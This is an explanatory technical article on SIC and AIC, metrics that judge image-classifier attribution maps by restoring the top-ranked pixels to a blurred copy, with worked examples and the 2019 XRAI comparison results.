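# Softmax and Accuracy Information Curves: testing image explanations by restoring important regions to a blurred picture

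## Attribution maps and the problem of testing them

Some explanations of image classifiers rank the parts of a picture by importance. These explanations are easy to produce but hard to check, so Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google Research introduced two related tests for them, Softmax Information Curves (SIC) and Accuracy Information Curves (AIC). Both appeared in *XRAI* (2019), a paper named after the explanation method it also proposes. Each test restores the parts to a blurred copy in order of importance and records how quickly the classifier returns to its original answer.

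### Classifiers, softmax scores and maps

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Suppose such a network receives a photograph of a Norfolk terrier on a lawn. It computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

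$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

$P_c$ is the softmax score. If "Norfolk terrier" gets 0.90, the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.10. Every class appears in the denominator, so a class's softmax score can rise without new evidence for that class if another class's raw score falls. In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, a picture of a cat scores 1.0 for "cat", and adding a dog lowers that score to 0.6, even though the cat has not changed.

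An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the classifier's output. People usually view it as a heat map over the photograph. Five attribution methods appear repeatedly in the literature on SIC and AIC.

The simplest method uses plain gradients. For every pixel, it measures how much the terrier score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues justify this by analogy with a linear model, where the weight on a pixel is its importance. The gradient supplies the weights of the best linear approximation near this photograph. But a network's output can go flat, and the gradient is then zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient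 is zero, so the method assigns $x$ no importance, even though the output depends on nothing else.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A pixel with value zero therefore always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that if zero encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

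Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the photograph with a reference image that stands for the absence of anything to recognise, normally an all-black picture. It fades the photograph in from the reference and adds up the gradients along the way. For pixel $i$, with photograph $x$, reference $x'$ and network output $F$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

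The scores over all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the map accounts for the whole difference between the output on the photograph and the output on black. The flat stretch no longer matters, because the path from the reference crosses the slope. However, the map depends on the choice of reference, because the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero wherever the photograph matches it. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that IG with a black reference missed the centre of a black beetle and highlighted the bright background.

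SmoothGrad makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the gradient at a single pixel can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person, so any one gradient value is fairly uninformative. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent worked well in their examples, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

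Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), starts deeper in the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together, discards negative values and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. On a picture containing a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat but not the dog.

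The maps from these methods look very different. Plain gradients, gradient times input and IG score pixels one at a time and give grainy maps of scattered bright dots. SmoothGrad also scores individual pixels, but its averaging removes much of the speckle. Grad-CAM gives smooth regions because its grid is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered a patch 16 pixels across on a photograph 224 pixels wide. A smooth map is not necessarily better. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the grain could be accurate, because scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision.

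### Why there is no answer key

An easy way to test a map is to measure how much of it falls inside a box or outline that people have drawn around the terrier. Many thousands of photographs have such annotations, but they only mark where the object is, and the map is supposed to show what the classifier used. If most terriers in the training photographs sat on grass, the network may rely partly on grass. An accurate map would then highlight the grass too, and would score worse than an inaccurate map that highlighted only the dog.

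In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) applied their method to a picture that a network had labelled "chocolate sauce". It highlighted a spoon, where they had expected the sauce-filled jar. When they obscured each object in turn, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. They suggest this is because the training photographs for that class contain more spoons than jars. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) states more generally that ground-truth annotations exist for an object's location but not for attribution. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) likewise note that ground truth independent of human judgement is rare outside synthetic settings.

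Looking at a map also does not show whether it reflects what the classifier used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that some maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. A crisp outline of the terrier could therefore come from a procedure that ignores the classifier. When a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a strange model or a bad attribution method, as Sundararajan and colleagues observe.

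*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language models, distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show the gap between the two in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which tests seven kinds of map on a classifier of breast MRI scans. On the malignant scan they display, every map made for the malignant class highlighted the lesion, but the methods differed substantially when the researchers measured how much the marked regions affected the output.

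### Faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity

For a map of one photograph, faithfulness means how accurately the map reflects what the model does on that photograph. That definition leaves a good deal open, and two more precise properties fill part of the gap. A region is sufficient if the classifier still gives its answer when the region is all that remains. It is necessary if the classifier loses its answer when the region is gone. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the usual formulas, which come from work on text. With $s(x)$ the score for the full input, $x^R$ the input reduced to region $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input without it:

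$$\text{sufficiency loss} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{necessity loss} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good region has a small sufficiency loss and a large necessity loss. (The second measure usually goes by the name of comprehensiveness.)

Now put a second terrier on the lawn, so that either dog is enough for the label, and compare two regions with equal numbers of pixels. Region A is the whole of the left dog. Region B is the two faces. The scores here are invented:

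| | Full picture | Region alone | Region removed | Sufficiency loss | Necessity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left dog | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B: both faces | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A scores higher on sufficiency and B scores higher on necessity. Both regions are correct about the model, since the left dog is enough for the answer, and the answer depends more on the two faces together. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks higher. SIC and AIC test sufficiency because they restore regions.

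Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show the same difference in a real photograph of seals. The smallest region that kept the classifier over 90 per cent confident was a small piece of one seal's whiskered face, which they thought even a person would struggle to recognise. The smallest region whose removal stopped the classifier from giving that answer was much larger.

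Even when a region is sufficient for a label, adding more of the picture can change that label. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug that was enough for the label "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the complete photograph is again labelled "ladybug". They also found that a region can be enough for the label but give much lower confidence than the full picture. A few pixels of a washbasin kept the right class with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the full picture.

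### Searching for a region, and scoring a ranking

The older approach to testing sufficiency looks for the smallest sufficient region directly. Fong and Vedaldi call it the preservation game. Let $m$ be a mask over the photograph $x_0$ that is 1 where the picture stays and 0 where it goes, let $\Phi$ apply the mask, and let $f_c$ be the score for the class. The search is then for

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

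The first term penalizes every pixel kept, the second rewards a high score, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Dabkowski and Gal turned this idea into a metric for any map. They cut out the smallest rectangle containing the region the map marks, feed it to the classifier, and compute $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$, where $a$ is the fraction of the picture the rectangle covers and $p$ is the resulting probability. Lower values are better. A rectangle covering a fifth of the picture with $p = 0.9$ gets about −1.5, and the whole picture with the same $p$ gets about +0.1. On the two-terrier photograph, this metric would penalize a map for marking both dogs, because one rectangle around both includes all the lawn between them.

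A single region also leaves out the parts of the image that are next in importance. Kapishnikov and colleagues give the example of a husky on snow. Even when the husky alone is enough to produce the right label, someone checking the model would want to know that the snow ranks second.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined insertion and deletion scores, which use the whole ranking. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph, most important first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

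The two scores can differ because insertion tests whether regions are sufficient for the prediction, while deletion tests whether they are necessary. A map that ranks all of the left terrier first should do very well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the probability stays high until the second dog starts to be removed. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion tends to reward spread-out maps, which bring in useful secondary evidence, while deletion tends to reward sharp ones. It favors deletion because that test starts from the real photograph and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it.

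### Cut-out pixels and unfamiliar inputs

All of these tests give the classifier altered pictures that differ from ordinary photographs. Blacking out a terrier on a lawn, for example, leaves a black, dog-shaped hole with a hard edge. If the score drops, it may be because the dog mattered or because the network's training pictures contained nothing like the hole. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 and gave it as a reason for deriving their method from axioms. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed it by also removing the top-ranked pixels from the training pictures and training a new network on the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts this test among the more defensible criteria, but every point on the curve requires a full training run, and the new network is not the one the map was meant to explain.

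Filling in a removed region can add evidence as well as remove it. Dabkowski and Gal note that a classifier may treat a green patch as grass and raise the score of animals that often appear on grass. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may be classified as "balloon". When Fong and Vedaldi ran an unconstrained search for a mask that would lower the score, it sometimes produced swirls or sharp artificial marks that disrupted the classifier while leaving the object in place.

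The choice of replacement can affect scores enough to spoil a comparison. Poolpol and colleagues ran the deletion test with several replacements for the missing patches. With black patches, far darker than anything in the scans, the best map scored 0.346 and a random ordering 0.355, practically a tie. They then blocked the chosen patches inside the network's computation, which is possible only with transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches. The best score was now 0.336 and the random one 0.512, although the maps were the same and only the removal method had changed. The exact figures may not carry over, since they come from one medical task and a classifier that was right 57 per cent of the time.

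Blurring a region avoids leaving a plain-coloured hole, but it does not remove all the information there. Fong and Vedaldi found that blur is less likely to create artefacts than a constant colour or noise. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas for insertion for that reason, but kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Kapishnikov and colleagues also start from a blurred picture, citing the unintended effects of a sharp boundary between masked and unmasked areas. Dabkowski and Gal point out that the broad shapes of seashores and mountains survive blurring, and a heavily blurred picture of a terrier still shows a brown patch on a green field.

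## How the two curves are built and what the area means

Kapishnikov and colleagues call each partly sharpened picture a bokeh image, after the photographers' word for a blurred background. If the map ranks the right pixels first, the classifier should return to its original answer while most of the picture is still blurred. SIC plots the recovery of the softmax score, and AIC plots the share of pictures that the classifier gets right.

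### From one photograph to a series of points

Let $x$ be the photograph, $b$ its blurred copy, $c$ the class that the map explains, and $a_i$ the map's score for pixel $i$. Sort the pixels by $a_i$, highest first, and let $m_k(i)$ be 1 for pixels in the top $k$ per cent and 0 for the others. The bokeh image takes the top pixels from the photograph and the rest from the blurred copy:

$$z_k(i) = m_k(i)\,x(i) + (1 - m_k(i))\,b(i)$$

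Here $k$ is the percentage of pixels restored, so the picture is the blurred copy at $k = 0$ and the original photograph at $k = 100$. For a picture 224 pixels square, $k = 10$ restores 5,018 of the 50,176 pixels.

Many attribution methods score the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately, so the three scores have to be merged before the pixels are ranked. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of IG and uses a related blur-based test, takes the largest absolute value of the three. This ranks strong evidence against a class as highly as strong evidence for it. In a picture of a cat and a dog, for example, the dog's pixels may have large negative scores for "cat". A ranking by absolute value would restore them early even though they lower the model's score for "cat", while a ranking that kept the sign would restore them last.

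To place a bokeh image on the horizontal axis, the test compresses it and compares its file size with that of the compressed original. With $C(\cdot)$ for the compressed size in bytes, the information level is

$$I_k = \frac{C(z_k)}{C(x)}$$

If the photograph takes up 100 kilobytes and its blurred copy 20, the curve starts at $I_0 = 0.20$. Lossless formats, which reproduce every pixel exactly, save space wherever a pixel is predictable from its neighbours, so blurred regions compress better than fine detail. Kapishnikov and colleagues use the size of the WebP file to approximate the image's entropy, a measure of how much information it contains, because computing entropy exactly is not feasible. *IDGI* (2023), a paper on removing noise from IG maps, calls the ratio of file sizes "normalized entropy".

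The classifier then runs on the bokeh image. SIC uses the softmax ratio $r_k$, and AIC uses a mark $h_k$ for whether the class still comes first:

$$r_k = \frac{P_c(z_k)}{P_c(x)}, \qquad h_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \text{ has the highest score on } z_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $P_c(x)$ makes confident and hesitant classifications comparable. If the network gave "Norfolk terrier" a score of 0.50 on the full photograph, a score of 0.45 on a bokeh image counts as a recovery of 0.90. The ratio can go above 1. In the earlier example of a cat that scores 1.0 alone and 0.6 beside a dog, a bokeh image with a sharp cat and an unrecognisable dog could have a ratio of $1.0/0.6 \approx 1.67$.

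The ratio can be low even when the mark is 1. The few washbasin pixels that kept the right class at very low confidence give $h = 1$ with $r = 0.07$. The ratio can also be high when the mark is 0. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.30 on the full photograph and 0.29 on a bokeh image, where a rival class has 0.31. Then $r = 0.97$ and $h = 0$.

The procedure repeats for a series of values of $k$. *IDGI* uses 25, spread from 0 to 100, so each photograph contributes 25 points. It tests 11 classifiers on between 33,000 and 39,000 photographs each, or more than 800,000 bokeh images for every pairing of a classifier with an attribution method. This takes a lot of computation but no training. Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022), in *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients*, also measure accuracy and relative softmax on bokeh images. They point out that a test that removes pixels and retrains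 the network can fail when the training pictures contain redundant evidence, because the retrained network does well without the removed parts. Redundancy is less of a problem for a test that restores pixels, because any one of the redundant parts can bring the answer back.

### From many photographs to two curves

The points from all the photographs now go into groups by information level. *IDGI* uses 100 groups. If $B_j$ is the set of points in group $j$, then

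$$\mathrm{AIC}_j = \frac{1}{|B_j|} \sum_{B_j} h, \qquad \mathrm{SIC}_j = \operatorname{median}_{B_j}\, r$$

Kapishnikov and colleagues mention only the proportion of the original softmax score when they define SIC, but they label their plotted curves as medians. *IDGI* and the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) both specify the median.

Suppose one group holds five bokeh images with ratios of 0.02, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, and the classifier gets only the last three right. The AIC value is the accuracy, 3/5 or 0.6, and the SIC value is the median ratio, 0.9. The two values differ because SIC uses the median; the mean ratio would be 0.59, almost the same as the accuracy.

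The median does not depend on how far the ratios below it fall. If the two lowest images had ratios of 0.85, the median would still be 0.9. SIC can therefore be 0.9 at an information level where nearly half the images have failed. The median can also change abruptly. If the middle image's ratio dropped from 0.90 to 0.15 and the image was no longer classified correctly, accuracy would fall by 0.2 and the median by 0.75. When most ratios are near 0 or 1, as they are here, SIC stays low until about half the images in a group have recovered and then climbs steeply, while AIC climbs gradually.

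Joining the values of successive groups gives the two curves. The area under each one then condenses it to a single number. With $y_j$ for the value of the curve at information level $u_j$, the trapezoidal rule gives

$$\text{area} = \sum_j (u_{j+1} - u_j)\,\frac{y_j + y_{j+1}}{2}$$

### Why the horizontal axis is file size

The share of pixels restored would be a simpler horizontal axis. *A-FMI* (2021) uses it for a similar pair of curves. Its test starts from a black image, adds the top-ranked pixels in steps of 5 per cent, and plots accuracy and softmax ratio against the percentage added.

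Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that this kind of axis heavily penalizes maps that mark connected regions, because the same number of pixels can span much more of the picture when they are far apart. A tenth of a picture 224 pixels square is 5,018 pixels. In one block, they form a patch about 71 pixels on each side, perhaps the terrier's head. Spread evenly, they form a grid of about 71 by 71 samples from the whole photograph, effectively a thumbnail of the terrier and the lawn. The patch and the thumbnail have the same pixel count, but the thumbnail's scattered pixels add more to the compressed size, because an isolated sharp pixel in a blurred area is hard to predict from its neighbours and so takes more bytes.

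Their other argument is that pixels along edges convey more than pixels in smooth areas. A sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur with the same number of pixels. When a map restores outlines, the extra information moves the picture further along a file-size axis.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with made-up figures for a single photograph. Map A marks a compact region and map B marks scattered dots. They give the same softmax ratios at every stage and differ only in how well their bokeh images compress:

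| Pixels restored | Softmax ratio, both maps | Information level, map A | Information level, map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against the share of pixels, both maps have the same area:

$$0.1 \times 0.425 + 0.2 \times 0.875 + 0.7 \times 0.975 = 0.90$$

The factors 0.425, 0.875 and 0.975 are the average ratios over the three stretches. For the information axis, first rescale the levels so that the blurred copy counts as 0 and the photograph as 1:

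$$u = \frac{I - I_0}{1 - I_0}$$

Map A's levels become 0, 0.1875, 0.5 and 1. Map B's become 0, 0.5, 0.8125 and 1. The areas are then

$$\text{A: } 0.1875 \times 0.425 + 0.3125 \times 0.875 + 0.5 \times 0.975 \approx 0.84$$

$$\text{B: } 0.5 \times 0.425 + 0.3125 \times 0.875 + 0.1875 \times 0.975 \approx 0.67$$

The classifier responded identically to the two maps, so the whole difference of 0.17 comes from file sizes. B's lower score seems right if its dots gave the classifier a coarse view of the entire scene, because B then recovered the answer by showing more of the picture. But the classifier may rely on small, scattered details, a possibility that Smilkov and colleagues left open for grainy maps. In that case, B gets the lower score even though it is accurate.

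Kapishnikov and colleagues also defend the horizontal axis on the grounds that cluttered pictures take more mental effort to read. That is a reason to prefer tidy maps, but it is not evidence that tidy maps are more faithful. It also makes part of the case for the axis depend on what people find easy to read, which fits a little awkwardly with the usual description of the tests. The documentation of PAIR's *Saliency Library*, a Google team's public software package, says that the package implements the Performance Information Curve (PIC), the common name for SIC and AIC, and calls PIC "a human independent metric". Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, similarly write that SIC judges a map from the model's perspective "without any human involvement". These descriptions are true in the sense that nobody has to outline objects or rate heat maps.

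The formula also doesn't guarantee that $I_k$ stays below 1 or rises at every step. Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary photograph tend to resemble each other, and sharp pixels sprinkled over a blur can break that pattern. A very grainy map could therefore produce a bokeh image with a larger file size than the photograph, and its information level would pass 1 and later come back down.

### What the area measures

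On the rescaled axis, the area under each curve is the curve's average height. The AIC area is therefore the expected accuracy at an information level picked at random between the blurred copy and the photograph, and the SIC area is the expected median ratio. Map A's 0.84 means that the softmax score averages 84 per cent of its original value across all information levels.

For a curve that never falls and ends at 1, the same number has a second reading. Let $u(t)$ be the information level at which the curve reaches a recovery of $t$. Then

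$$1 - \text{area} = \int_0^1 u(t)\, dt$$

One minus the area under the curve is the information needed to reach a recovery target, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. On average, map A needs 16 per cent of the information missing from the blurred copy, and map B needs 33 per cent. Kapishnikov and colleagues explained SIC similarly in 2021, saying that a method that focuses better on what the model is using should reach the original softmax value sooner.

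The average gives every information level equal weight, so the late stages, when most of the detail is back and the classifier's output has usually settled, count as much as the early ones. In the example, the last 70 per cent of the pixels take up half of map A's axis but only 19 per cent of map B's. Much of A's advantage comes from that half, where its ratio is already between 0.95 and 1.

The area depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Suppose three regions of a picture have scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 in one map and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in another. The first map shows one dominant region and the second shows three that matter about equally, but both restore the regions in the same order, so they produce the same bokeh images and the same curves. In general, replacing every score $a_i$ by $g(a_i)$ leaves the area unchanged for any strictly increasing function $g$.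 The area therefore doesn't test whether the scores have the right sizes. For instance, IG's guarantee that its scores add up to the change in the network's output affects the area only through the ranking.

Two maps can also reach the same area by different routes. Consider these ratios, again made up, on the rescaled axis:

| Information level | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
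| Map C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Map D | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

The curves cross at an information level of about 0.43. Map C is better for finding a small region that restores much of the score, while D is better for reaching full recovery without restoring the whole picture. Readers can see this difference in the curves but not in a table of areas.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compare the area to the one under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a yes-or-no classifier's correct detections against its false alarms at every possible threshold. Both areas avoid picking a single threshold, but SIC and AIC have no fixed reference point like the ROC area of 0.5 for random guessing. Any ranking ends with the complete photograph and full recovery, so even a random map has some area under its curve. A straight line from 0 to 1 would give 0.5, and the random maps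 in the 2019 experiments scored between 0.28 and 0.47, depending on the classifier and the curve. An area of 0.60 is therefore hard to interpret without the area of a random map under the same settings.

### Choices left open

The 2019 paper does not specify the type of blur, the number of thresholds or the number of groups, so later researchers chose their own. As a result, areas from different papers can differ widely. For IG with a black reference on a classifier called ResNet50-V2, the SIC area is 0.515 in the 2019 paper and 0.077 in *IDGI*, a nearly sevenfold difference for nominally the same test of the same method. Both papers used validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The trained networks may have differed, and the gap has no single obvious cause.

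Blur is the most visible of these decisions. *IDGI* uses a Gaussian blur, a weighted average that favours nearby pixels, with a radius of 20 pixels. A fixed radius blurs a small picture more strongly than a large one, because 20 pixels is 9 per cent of the width of a 224-pixel picture but 4 per cent of a 500-pixel one. *FRInGe* averages over a window that grows with the picture's resolution. A weak blur leaves the terrier half recognisable, so every map starts with a high ratio and the areas are close together.

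One remedy is to rescale the vertical axis too. *FRInGe* measures the target class's confidence relative to both the blurred copy and the photograph, and then clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

$$\tilde r_k = \frac{P_c(z_k) - P_c(b)}{P_c(x) - P_c(b)}$$

If the blurred copy has 60 per cent of the original score and a bokeh image has 80 per cent, the plain ratio is 0.80 and the rescaled one is 0.50. Rescaling removes the blurred background's contribution from the map's score. Clipping keeps cases like the cat and dog from scoring above full recovery. SIC as Kapishnikov and colleagues defined it in 2019 includes neither rescaling nor clipping.

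Rescaling the horizontal axis matters at least as much. The worked example rescaled the axis to put the blurred copy at 0. On the raw axis the curves start at 0.20. If the stretch below 0.20 adds no area, map A's area drops from 0.84 to 0.67, about the same as map B's rescaled area, and map B's drops from 0.67 to 0.54. Even a perfect map could not score above 0.80. The order of the maps stays the same for a single photograph, because every area shrinks by the same factor, but it could change across many photographs, since each has its own starting level.

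Researchers have also replaced file size itself. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) adapts the curves to show how a classifier's uncertainty falls as pixels return, and it allows either file size or a second-order Shannon entropy as the measure of information. *IDGI* proposes MS-SSIM, a score for how alike two images look. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, use the entropy of the image's brightness histogram. With $p_i$ for the share of pixels at brightness level $i$, out of 256 levels, it is

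$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{256} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

They consider this a more direct measure than file size. But a histogram only counts how many pixels have each brightness, not where they are. Shuffling all the pixels of a brain scan would leave $H$ unchanged, while the compressed file would become much larger. The main reason for using an information axis was that scattered pixels counted as more information than clustered ones, and with $H$ they no longer do.

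This may partly explain why, in the same study, a random map had the highest SIC area on brain scans, 0.705, ahead of every attribution method. The small number of classes may also have raised the score. The classifier chooses among three kinds of tumour, so even a network that can't tell them apart gives each a probability of about 0.33, compared with 0.001 for a network with 1,000 classes. The softmax ratio therefore starts well above zero whatever the map restores. Brima and Atemkeng conclude that SIC needs careful interpretation and that their random map may have kept some critical regions by chance.

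Pooling points from many photographs, as *IDGI* does, also means that different parts of the curve describe different pictures. Suppose one photograph's blurred copy has an information level of 0.10 and another's has 0.40. Unless the file size dips during restoration, only the first photograph can contribute points between those levels. Points at low levels tend to come from pictures with a lot of fine detail, since blurring removes most of their bytes. Grainy maps can leave gaps too. Map B jumps from 0.20 to 0.60 when the first tenth of the pixels returns, so it adds nothing to the groups in between. *IDGI* reports that its curves vary a lot at low information levels because those groups hold too few images. The alternative is to draw a curve for each photograph, read off its value at a fixed set of levels, and then take the median or the accuracy across photographs. Every photograph then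 counts at every level, but this requires interpolating across the gaps.

A single photograph's curve can also drop before it recovers. An extreme case is the ladybug that was briefly classified as an "eft" as more of its pixels appeared. An evaluator can keep such dips or replace each value with the highest one reached so far. For ratios of 0.05, 0.90, 0.60 and 1 at rescaled levels of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the area is 0.71 with the dip and 0.82 without it. Removing dips makes sense when measuring how little information is enough to bring the answer back at least once. Keeping them shows whether the answer is stable as more of the picture returns, which seems closer to what someone relying on the explanation would want to know.

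The last decision is which photographs to include. *IDGI* keeps only those that the classifier labels correctly, which is between 33,000 and 39,000 of the 50,000, depending on the classifier. In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues kept those whose correct class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes. With *IDGI*'s stricter filter, AIC ends at 1 because the classifier is right about every complete photograph. Without any filter, it would end at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, roughly 0.66 to 0.78 for the networks in *IDGI*. The stricter filter also excludes the classifier's mistakes from the test, though these are often what people most want an attribution map to explain.

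## The first test: nine methods on ImageNet in 2019

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed SIC and AIC and first used them to compare nine ways of ranking the pixels of ImageNet photographs. Seven were attribution methods, and two were controls that ignore the classifier. One of the seven was their own method, XRAI, which ranks regions of a photograph instead of single pixels. XRAI came first in most of the test. The first version of the paper, *Segment Integrated Gradients* (2019), by Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, used a different name for XRAI.

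### How XRAI builds regions

Kapishnikov and colleagues developed XRAI in response to a weakness they found in IG. They built artificial functions with two inputs, each a brightness from 0 to 255. The output was 1.0 when both inputs were 127. At the other points of a 20-by-20 grid it was a random value of at most 0.5, with smooth interpolation in between. Both inputs matter equally at the peak, because a small change in either one makes the output fall sharply. Yet IG sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, because its path from the reference crosses distant parts of the function that are unrelated to the peak. Plain gradients and gradient times input also failed, since the gradient at the top of a peak is zero for both inputs. But the two IG scores always added up to the right total, so the researchers concluded that sums over regions are more reliable than the scores of single pixels.

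The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The two inputs make up the whole of this tiny picture, and IG guarantees by construction the total over a whole picture, but not over a region of a photograph. Pooling may still help by cancelling errors in neighbouring pixels. In the paper's photograph of a balloon, some areas with strong pixel scores drop out when summed, because positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

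XRAI first divides the photograph into segments with a standard algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. It does this six times, from fine to coarse, so that the result does not depend on one setting, and it discards segments smaller than 20 pixels. This gives about 1,000 overlapping segments per photograph. XRAI also widens every segment by 5 pixels, because segment borders tend to follow edges in the picture and the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together.

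Next it computes IG against both a black reference and a white one. Using both avoids the problem with the black beetle, where a black reference missed the beetle's centre. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of brightness $x$ is $x$ away from black and $1 - x$ away from white. IG uses these distances as weights, and they always add up to 1, so every pixel gets the same total weight however dark or bright it is. Several random references would also address the problem, but the map would change from run to run, and Kapishnikov and colleagues thought random patterns were more likely to produce spurious high scores.

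XRAI then adds segments one at a time. Let $M$ be the area selected so far and $A_i$ the IG score of pixel $i$. For every remaining segment $s$, the method computes the average score of the pixels that $s$ would add:

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

The segment with the highest $g_s$ joins $M$, and the calculation repeats. This can continue until $M$ covers the whole photograph. The ranking is the order in which the segments joined.

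Recalculating after every step matters because the segments overlap. In this invented example, the whole dog includes its face:

| Segment | Pixels | Total IG score | Score per 1,000 new pixels, at the start | The same, once the face is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 400 | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
| Whole dog | 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.175 |
| Strip of lawn | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The face goes first. The whole dog initially ranks above the lawn, but much of its score comes from the face. The dog's other 1,600 pixels average only 0.175 per 1,000, so the lawn goes second.

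The sums keep their signs. In the earlier picture of a cat beside a dog, the dog counts against "cat", so its region should have a negative total and rank late for that class. Plain gradients highlighted both animals, whichever class the researchers were explaining.

### The areas

The test used two convolutional networks, ResNet50-V2 and Inception. It included three versions of IG: one with a black reference, one with black and white references, and one with four random references.

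| Method | ResNet SIC | ResNet AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, four random | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| Gradients | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
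| Edge detector (control) | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random map (control) | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI has the largest area in three columns, and Grad-CAM has the largest in the SIC column for ResNet. In the caption to the plotted curves, Kapishnikov and colleagues write that XRAI "outperforms all other methods", with Grad-CAM close behind. This is true of the two plots shown, SIC for Inception and AIC for ResNet, but the SIC curves for ResNet are not plotted. In the abstract, they claim more broadly that XRAI produces better results than other saliency methods for common models. The table supports that claim against the pixel methods but hardly against Grad-CAM.

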